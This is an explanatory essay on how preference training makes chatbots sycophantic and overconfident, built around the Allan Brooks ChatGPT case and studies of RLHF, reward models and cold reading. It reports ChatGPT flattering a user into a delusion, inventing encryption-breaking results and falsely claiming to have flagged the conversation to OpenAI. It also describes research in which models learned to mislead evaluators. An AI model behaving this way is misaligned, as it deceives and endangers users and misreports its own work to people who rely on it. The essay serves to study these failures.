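In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He formed this belief while talking with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote 90,000 words in the conversation, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The New York Times obtained the transcript and reported on it that August, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the report in full.

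He had some reason to trust ChatGPT. For a couple of years he had asked it for recipes and life advice, and once whether a helping of shepherd's pie would kill his dog, and he "always felt like it was right". But this track record was in subjects far from number theory. The conversation began when his son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation. He later remarked that physicists seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, said the tone turned from straightforward to flattering with that reply. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually flattering update the month before.

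Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him every time, but not always in the same way.

| What Brooks doubted or wanted | What ChatGPT replied | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he sounded delusional | He was "not even remotely crazy" | Reassurance by approval |
| Whether someone who had not finished high school could do this | A list of people without degrees who "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci | Reassurance by selected examples |
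| Proof that the formula worked | Simulations that had supposedly broken standard encryption | Elaboration |
| Why the experts he wrote to did not reply | His findings were too serious | Elaboration |
| Whether the whole thing was a hallucination | "The work is sound" | Confidence |

The first of these questions invited reassurance about himself. Futurism quotes him asking ChatGPT to be honest and then asking whether he sounded crazy or delusional. A sane person can have a worthless formula, so even a true answer would not have told him much about the mathematics. The list of famous autodidacts had a similar flaw, because it left out everyone without a degree whose grand theory was wrong.

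Brooks asked a better question when he asked for proof, but he couldn't assess the answer. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break encryption, and when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who looked at the material for the newspaper, said it mixed precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, which would make a mathematician wary. He added that chatbots give long, polished replies, often in numbered lists that look rigorous. Brooks had hundreds of thousands of words of this, in which the programs that ran looked no different from the results ChatGPT had made up.

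ChatGPT's explanation of the experts' silence did the most damage, because it made evidence against Brooks's theory look like evidence for it. Security officials ignore most strangers who claim to have broken encryption, so Brooks should have expected silence if he was wrong. ChatGPT told him the silence showed how serious his findings were, and later that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The only person who responded, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof.

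ChatGPT would apparently have given Brooks its more than 50 reassurances whether or not the formula worked, so together they were no better evidence than the agreement of the thousand followers of Goldman's guru, even if they may have felt like a great deal of support. The standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't help either, because it appeared under every conversation, true or false. ChatGPT also repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this was untrue, and describes a later analysis of the transcript by Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI.

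It is unclear how far the case applies to other users. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, which he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks's best friend was also drawn in, though he mostly followed events through screenshots and messages, so the material could persuade someone who had not spent 300 hours with the chatbot. Brooks now belongs to a support group for people with similar experiences (Michigan Public, 2026). The group's existence shows that his case is not unique, but it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

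Brooks stopped believing when he consulted a different source. The experts' continued silence bothered him, and when ChatGPT insisted again that the work was sound, he described the whole project to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. The concession was weak evidence by itself, since a chatbot that agrees with its user will probably agree eventually when he says it is wrong. ChatGPT's warmth was appropriate when it acknowledged his distress, consoled him and suggested professional help, but this came three weeks late, and only after he said that the experience had made his mental health far worse.

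The New York Times gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation, so Gemini was not simply a more honest chatbot. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The newspaper gave them fewer than 20 messages each time, so the effect did not require a million-word conversation.

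The difference was that Brooks had given Gemini the entire claim in one message, with no history of agreement to continue. Like the silent experts, Gemini had not worked through his mathematics. It had only his description of what he and a chatbot had built in a few weeks and what their work could supposedly do, but that was enough to show that the claim was very unlikely.

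## How training on human ratings produces these cues

ChatGPT kept reassuring Allan Brooks, and Gemini and Claude did much the same when The New York Times gave them parts of his conversation. Three companies built these systems, but developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. If people prefer answers that sound confident, go into detail or take their side, this training can teach a model to write such answers without anyone intending it.

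### From a rater's choice to a trained model

At first, a language model has only learned to continue text. If the knee patient typed a question into it, it might produce more questions, as a page from a health forum would. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers before they begin preference training. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps.

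1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, called its reward.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

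The second step commonly uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula also works in reverse, so a rater's choices imply a difference in reward:

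reward of A − reward of B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices. Neither formula includes a term for accuracy, so the model rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters choose accurate answers and the model can distinguish them from inaccurate ones.

### What happens when raters seldom check

Suppose that raters check the facts in 30% of comparisons and then choose the correct answer, or choose at random if the answers are both right or both wrong. In the other 70%, they pick the more confident answer 70% of the time, or choose at random if the answers sound equally sure. (These figures are invented.)

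Suppose a rater checks the answers 30% of the time and otherwise picks the more confident one 70% of the time. A confident wrong answer can beat a plain correct one only when the rater doesn't check, so it wins 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the time. If both answers are correct, a rater who checks is equally likely to pick either, so the confident one wins 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 64%, of the time.

| First answer | Second answer | How often the first wins | Difference in reward |
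|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | Correct, plain | 64% | +0.58 |
| Correct, plain | Wrong, plain | 65% | +0.62 |
| Correct, confident | Wrong, plain | 79% | +1.32 |
| Wrong, confident | Correct, plain | 49% | −0.04 |

The reward model adds about 0.62 to an answer's score for being correct and about 0.58 for sounding confident. These weights can't match every row exactly, because they add up to less than 1.32. A confident wrong answer therefore scores only about 0.04 lower than a plain correct one. If raters checked fewer than about 29% of comparisons, the confident wrong answer would win more often than it lost.

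Training would favour answers that are both correct and confident. A model can sound confident even when it cannot work out the correct answer, and the reward model can detect confidence from the wording but often cannot detect errors that way. On hard questions, training may therefore make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an idealised formula for the third step of training, which we can write in terms of odds:

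odds after training = odds before × e^(pressure × difference in reward)

"Pressure" is how strongly training optimizes for reward. At a pressure of 5, a difference of 0.58 multiplies the odds of confident wording by about 18. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, and that before training it uses confident wording in 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then 78% likely to be right. If accuracy stays the same, training raises the two shares to 98% and 88%, and a confident answer is only 62% likely to be right. Confident wording is then almost useless as a cue, even though every rater preferred correct answers whenever they checked.

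More checking would help, but even if raters checked 90% of the time, confident wording would still win 52% of comparisons between two correct answers. The invented raters also penalise confident errors no more than hesitant ones. In the study by Sah and colleagues, people who estimated weights from photographs did penalise confident errors once they had seen the true weights. If raters did the same, the reward model would learn to favour hedging on doubtful answers.

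### What real raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of preference data, first tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models were more positive about an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Those models are now old, but the researchers also looked for the cause of this behaviour in the human ratings.

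"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the human rater had preferred, and was right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features, though raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

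No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify an effect of that size. A 56% chance of winning implies a difference in reward of 0.24. At a pressure of 5, that difference would raise the share of answers with the feature from 50% to 77%.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2. The model scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The contrast suggests that the reward model rewarded explanation as well as agreement.

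Human raters also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The raters could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Their errors therefore need not come from a wish to be flattered, since a well-written argument for a falsehood was enough to persuade some of them.

Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more varied than the early results implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The other two were Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by the public on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers used an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time,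 to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
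| Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for answers that correctly agreed with users' valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

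These results don't entirely rule out the ratings as a cause. The largest gap in the table is for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that took the user's side in moral and personal matters. The researchers also point out that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general even when raters care only about accuracy, because if most users in a dataset are right, those raters will usually choose answers that agree with the user.

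### When training amplifies agreement

Whether such a preference changes a model's behaviour depends on the answers the model might give. According to Shapira and colleagues, training increases agreement with a user's error if agreeing answers earn higher rewards than correcting ones, in a comparison that gives extra weight to very high-scoring answers. If the model already corrects the error almost every time, there are few agreeing answers for training to amplify. So a model that knows its facts well may be less prone to this effect on factual questions.

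The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, the selected answer was more often sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often sycophantic on the rest.

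The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on one question and more sycophantic on another. This fits Sharma and colleagues' mixed results for Claude 2. During training, the model's feedback became more biased towards users' preferences, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some forms of sycophancy fell. Sycophancy was also present before this stage of training, so ratings can't be its only source.

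Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts. If the knee patient wrongly believes that exercise will wear out her joint, she may prefer an answer that agrees with her, while an independent rater might not share her mistake.

### Do models learn to convince their evaluators?

Besides agreeing with raters, a model could learn to win their approval by making wrong answers more convincing, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and 10 students had ten minutes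 to decide whether it worked.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their answers, including many more of the wrong ones. Evaluators spent about as much time on the answers as before, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The reading model invented more plausible evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried.

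Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with this apparently strong evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. Their replication attempt, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, showed that the original code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore hardly have learned to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could score little except how convincing an argument sounded. After training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

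The replication used a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller corrections. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When the researchers kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect, but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended on the model or other details as well as the shortened passages.

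Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read a long source.

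The second point has some merit, because many raters will face answers they can't check. But a company that trained a model without showing it the text it was supposed to read would normally consider this a bug. The original study shows that training can lead people to accept more wrong answers when the reward model has little access to the truth, but not how often ordinary training has this effect. The programming result is even weaker evidence about preference training, because its reward came from automatic tests and about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

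### Longer and surer answers

Training on human ratings also pushes models towards long, assertive answers. Wen and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that people approve flawed answers if they are assertive (Tom Hosking and others, 2023) or wordy (Samia Kabir and others). They also report that a model Prasann Singhal and others trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer answers of lower quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of these problems, concludes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

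Length may be especially easy for training to exploit because it has no natural maximum. Suppose that raters choose an answer 55% of the time when it is 50 words longer than an equally accurate rival. Each extra 50 words then adds 0.20 to the reward, so adding 150 words raises it about as much as being correct did in the invented example. Raters would eventually tire of reading, but a reward model's training data might not include enough overlong answers for it to learn where that point lies.

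Raters may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. It can contain a useful explanation or a warning that a shorter one leaves out, and in the 2023 experiment on misconceptions, corrections with explanations did clearly better than bare ones. A reward model that can't distinguish useful detail from padding will encourage both. This would help produce the kind of long, fluent explanations that, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

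### Tests that reward guessing

Models might still present guesses as facts even if raters didn't prefer confidence, because most tests of their knowledge give no credit for answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models with students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores zero. (A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement by a model.) They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

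Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses on all 30 and gets 6 right. On an ordinary test, which counts only correct answers, the first scores 70 and the second scores 76. A developer who chose by score would release the second, even though it gave 24 false answers.

Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, though its grading guide might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained errors. The researchers propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than a certain percentage sure. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects:

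p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the guessing model's score falls to 76 − 24 = 52, while the honest model still scores 70. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the guessing model's score falls to −140.

The arithmetic is sound, but whether such tests would make chatbots more honest depends on how developers respond to them. Some errors also arise before anyone rates or tests a model. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, appear only once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. They also note that RLHF has reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Preference training can therefore make a model more accurate overall but still leave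 it too confident on questions it can't answer reliably.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

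OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

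OpenAI explained that it trains models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

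Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the version because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to rate flattering replies more highly, as Cheng and colleagues later found. OpenAI had added user approval to the training and then relied partly on user approval to test the outcome.

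This is the clearest case in which rewarding approval seems to have made a deployed system more flattering. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the laboratory evidence, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in practice. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem, since Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began the following month.

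### Training that pushes the other way

Developers can avoid raters' biases where a computer can check the answer. They can run a program against tests or verify a mathematical proof, and reward the model only if its answer passes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But no program can check whether the knee patient should have an operation or whether a user treated her sister fairly. Rewarding only correctness also doesn't discourage guessing, for the same reason that ordinary tests don't.

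Calibration training tries to fix this by rewarding a model for stating how likely it is to be right. One standard method penalizes the model by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question. If it claims to be 95% sure, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36. If it claims to be 60% sure, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest it can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mehul Damani and others on training models to reason about their uncertainty. Any such method needs questions with known answers. A model that states accurate percentages may also still use confident language in the rest of its reply.

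Sycophancy needs a different correction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. For example, if answers that agree always get 0.3 more reward than answers that correct the user, the penalty should be 0.3. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The hard part is detecting agreement, because a model can agree through what it leaves out. Training may favour any forms of agreement that the detector misses.

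Another option is to replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. This removes raters' fatigue and vanity, but the criteria can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that sound desirable but might lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had AI judges turn selected values into grading criteria and trained a small Llama model on them. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed it. The effect is modest, especially as the researchers had searched for troublesome values. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

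They also measured sycophancy in 14 models, using 3,298 invented messages that might lead a chatbot to agree when it shouldn't. Adding a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, more than twice the effect of the judge's criteria, though the two experiments used different models. An earlier conversation with personal details also increased it, even when the details belonged to someone else. A long impersonal text slightly reduced it. So even if developers improve the ratings, a chatbot that remembers how much the knee patient wants an operation may be more likely to endorse one than the same chatbot in a new conversation.

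## The argument that generative systems automate the exploitation of trust

Preference training can favour confident, detailed and agreeable answers whether or not they are right. Before most of the experiments on this had appeared, Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about software, argued in *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023) that people find chatbots intelligent for much the same reason that they find psychics gifted. He described the chatbot as "an accidental automation" of the psychic's method. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called the analysis "damning and correct".

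The essay makes one claim about what language models can do and another about why people trust them. The claim about trust is much better, and it would still hold if the other were false.

### How a cold reading works

The psychic's method is called cold reading. *The cold reading technique* (Dutton, 1988) describes a psychic who makes calculated guesses about a client's background and problems, watches the reaction, and elaborates until the reading seems to fit that client alone. A psychic might tell a woman in her fifties that she is grieving for someone and regrets leaving something unsaid, both of which are likely at her age. If she answers that her father died in March, the psychic talks about her father, and she may later remember that the psychic knew about him from the start.

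Bjarnason lists several kinds of statement that make this easier. A "rainbow ruse" credits the client with a trait and its opposite, such as being calm but getting very angry when provoked. A "vanishing negative" is a question like "you don't play the piano?", which the psychic can claim as a success whatever the answer. In "shotgunning", the psychic makes many guesses quickly and the client remembers the hits. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, 20 independent guesses will include at least one hit 88% of the time.

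Cold reading relies at first on the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a general description of personality as specific to them. The best-known demonstration is psychologist Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire he had designed, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", most of which came from a news-stand astrology book.

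The students rated how well the sketch described them from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. Dickson and Kelly's review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, gives the average rating as 4.3. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves.

The students in Forer's experiment were probably right about most of the statements they accepted. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, and many people are. Their mistake was to treat the accuracy of the statements as evidence about the questionnaire. All but one student gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5 for revealing personality, and these ratings had no significant relation to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer had no comparison group with genuine sketches, so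 his experiment can't show how much better an accurate reading would have done. The test also came from the students' own lecturer, whom they had reason to believe.

Three weeks later, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Eight of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it less, and no student remembered giving a higher rating than they had. Ordinary forgetting should have produced some errors in both directions, because students who had given it a 4 could have remembered a 5. People who discover that something has fooled them may understate how much they believed it, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask chatbot users about their past trust.

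A chatbot could produce the same effect with the knee patient by telling her that her knee probably hurts more on stairs and stiffens when she sits for a long time. If this is true of 90% of people with knee pain, whatever the cause, she learns nothing about the cause of her own pain from the fact that the description fits her. But she may feel that the chatbot has understood her knee, and be more willing to believe what it says next, which might be advice about surgery.

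### From the psychic to the chatbot

Bjarnason matches each stage of a psychic's show to a stage in using a chatbot. The audience selects itself, since sceptics seldom go to psychics and people with no interest in AI seldom persist with chatbots. Publicity then sets expectations. A psychic's audience has learned that spirits are often hard to hear, and chatbot users have learned that the technology is at an early stage and sometimes "hallucinates". Both groups can therefore excuse the mistakes they notice.

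In Bjarnason's account, most users take an answer and leave, or rephrase the request until they get what they want. Others start a conversation. The model replies with plausible continuations of what they have written, which they read as considered responses from something that has understood them. They ask more questions, find more of the replies convincing, and become surer with each one. He stresses that these users mostly convince themselves, as the psychic's client does when she is the one who brings up her father.

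Hackenburg and colleagues recruited ordinary paid participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and found that AI systems persuaded them more than champion debaters did. The effect can therefore occur without self-selection, although self-selection was a reasonable guess about the early adopters of 2023.

The idea that expectations matter has better support. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and others in which people walked through a forest and tried to detect other beings, although there were none. People told to expect a 95% chance of meeting one reported more beings than people told to expect a 5% chance, and this expectation mattered more than whether mist obscured the view. However, the experiment did not test chatbots, and it measured false detections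 of a presence rather than trust in what a presence says.

Conversation may suggest a mind. In another experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, an adult chatted with a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box then turned, infants about a year old followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. The worry that this tendency could make people too trusting dates back to the first chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, warned that it easily created an "illusion of understanding" and that people might then credit it with judgement.

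Bjarnason also claims that intelligence gives no protection, and that people who think themselves clever may be easier to fool because they invent explanations for what they have seen. Forer's results slightly support the first claim, since students' ratings were unrelated to their grades on the next quiz. But 39 students from one class can't establish that intelligence makes no difference, and Bjarnason offers no experiment to show that it makes people easier to fool. People who did well on Palmeira and Heath's reasoning puzzles were warier of very confident forecasters, which suggests the opposite, at least for judgements based on confidence.

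### Whether the answers are only generic

Bjarnason argues that a chatbot's answers sound specific but are "statistically generic", because the model returns the kind of response that similar texts received in its training data. He concludes that the chatbot's reasoning is an illusion.

The argument confuses how a model produces an answer with what the answer contains. A forecast of "heavy rain in Leeds by noon" is produced using statistics, but it is a specific claim that would be false of most places on most days. Forer's sketch was generic in the stricter sense that he could have swapped any two students' copies. ELIZA's replies were nearly as generic, because the program mostly turned people's own words back into questions. But GPT-4o correctly answered most of the trivia questions that Steyvers and colleagues sampled, which would be impossible if its answers were interchangeable.

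Bjarnason could reply that the answers to trivia questions are somewhere in the training text, and he does say that a model trained on most of the web will have a response to almost anything. Unsolved problems are a harder test of the claim that models can only produce generic text, because nobody has written down the solutions. In a February 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained that when AI tools suggest answers to such problems, the answers usually come with no good indication of confidence or are presented as completely certain. Mathematicians would have no use for a signal of which suggestions to take seriously if all of them were empty generalities. The tools' success rate matters to mathematicians, but one correct, original proof is enough to refute the claim that models can only produce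 generic text.

So the psychic analogy fails as a general account of what these systems can do, but Tao's complaint still supports Bjarnason's argument about trust. Tao was describing tools that may be right about something nobody knew before. A mathematician cannot judge from the tools' manner whether they are right, but can at least check the proof.

The comparison also understates one danger. A psychic's vague statements are mostly true, so a client who believes them is wrong about the psychic's powers but not much else. A chatbot can tell the knee patient that a particular injection works in 70% of cases like hers. If she believes this and it is false, she is wrong about the injection and also trusts the chatbot too much.

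### The general argument

Without the psychic, and without the claim about generic text, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who cannot check an answer rely on its source's confidence, willingness to go deeper and reassurance.
2. Among people, these cues are informative because faking them is costly.
3. Generative systems produce the cues cheaply, whether or not the answer is right.
4. Training and competition favour systems that produce them.
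5. Users do not discount the cues enough to make up for this.

Therefore, generative systems gain trust on a large scale regardless of how accurate they are.

Each of these premises could be true even if the systems were intelligent and nobody intended to deceive. But all of them need qualifying, some heavily.

### Are people really so easy to win over?

Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Epistemic Vigilance* with Sperber and others, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most accounts suggest. In his view, propaganda, advertising and other forms of mass persuasion mostly fail because people check what they hear against what they already believe and what they know about the speaker.

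Some results with AI fit this view. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in participants' political opinions had faded months after their conversations. The studies by Fan and by Dietvorst also suggest that people lose trust in machines when they notice them making errors, sometimes too quickly.

But even a vigilant person needs evidence to judge by. The knee patient knows too little about cartilage to catch most false statements, so she has to rely on the source's cues. The more a system's cues resemble those of a good doctor, the less it helps her to examine them carefully. In the political experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

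Mercier's examples also differ from the patient's case. A voter who sees a party's advertisement did not ask for it and knows that the party wants something, whereas the patient chose to ask the chatbot and knows of no reason why it would mislead her. Mercier gives good reason to doubt that chatbots could change a whole population's settled opinions, but much less reason to think that people will resist a wrong answer to a question they have just asked.

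### Fraud is older than software

Confidence men exploited people's trust without computers. In the 1950s, the psychologist Ray Hyman taught a course at Harvard on how people are manipulated. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) recalls inviting pitchmen, encyclopedia salesmen, hypnotists, evangelists and confidence men to demonstrate their techniques to the class. If the cues people trust were already this easy to fake, it is not obvious that generative systems have made them less reliable.

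Generative systems change the exploitation of trust mostly by lowering the cost per victim. The psychic in Bjarnason's essay has staff who research the audience and mingle with it before the show, and then works on one person at a time. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words to Allan Brooks in three weeks. A con artist writing 1,000 words an hour would need 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work, to write that much to a single victim who had paid him very little. No human fraud could make money that way. Until recently, therefore, a person who received that much patient, detailed attention could reasonably infer that someone thought the subject was worth the effort.

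Printing also made it cheap to spread confident falsehoods, but a book can't respond to its reader. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words give the same reply however often one questions them. For more than two thousand years this limited what an author could fake in writing, because a reader could always think of a question that the author hadn't foreseen and the text didn't answer.

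The objection does expose a weakness in the premise about how hard the cues are to fake, because the three were never equally hard. Depth takes preparation or real knowledge, and warmth takes effort to keep up for years. Confidence is easier to fake, because anyone can say "definitely" and any penalty comes later. A person's confidence was therefore informative only where speaker and listener had the same interests or where bluffers faced a real risk of exposure. Generative systems have made much more difference to depth, which used to be the best of the three cues, than to confidence, which was never reliable on its own.

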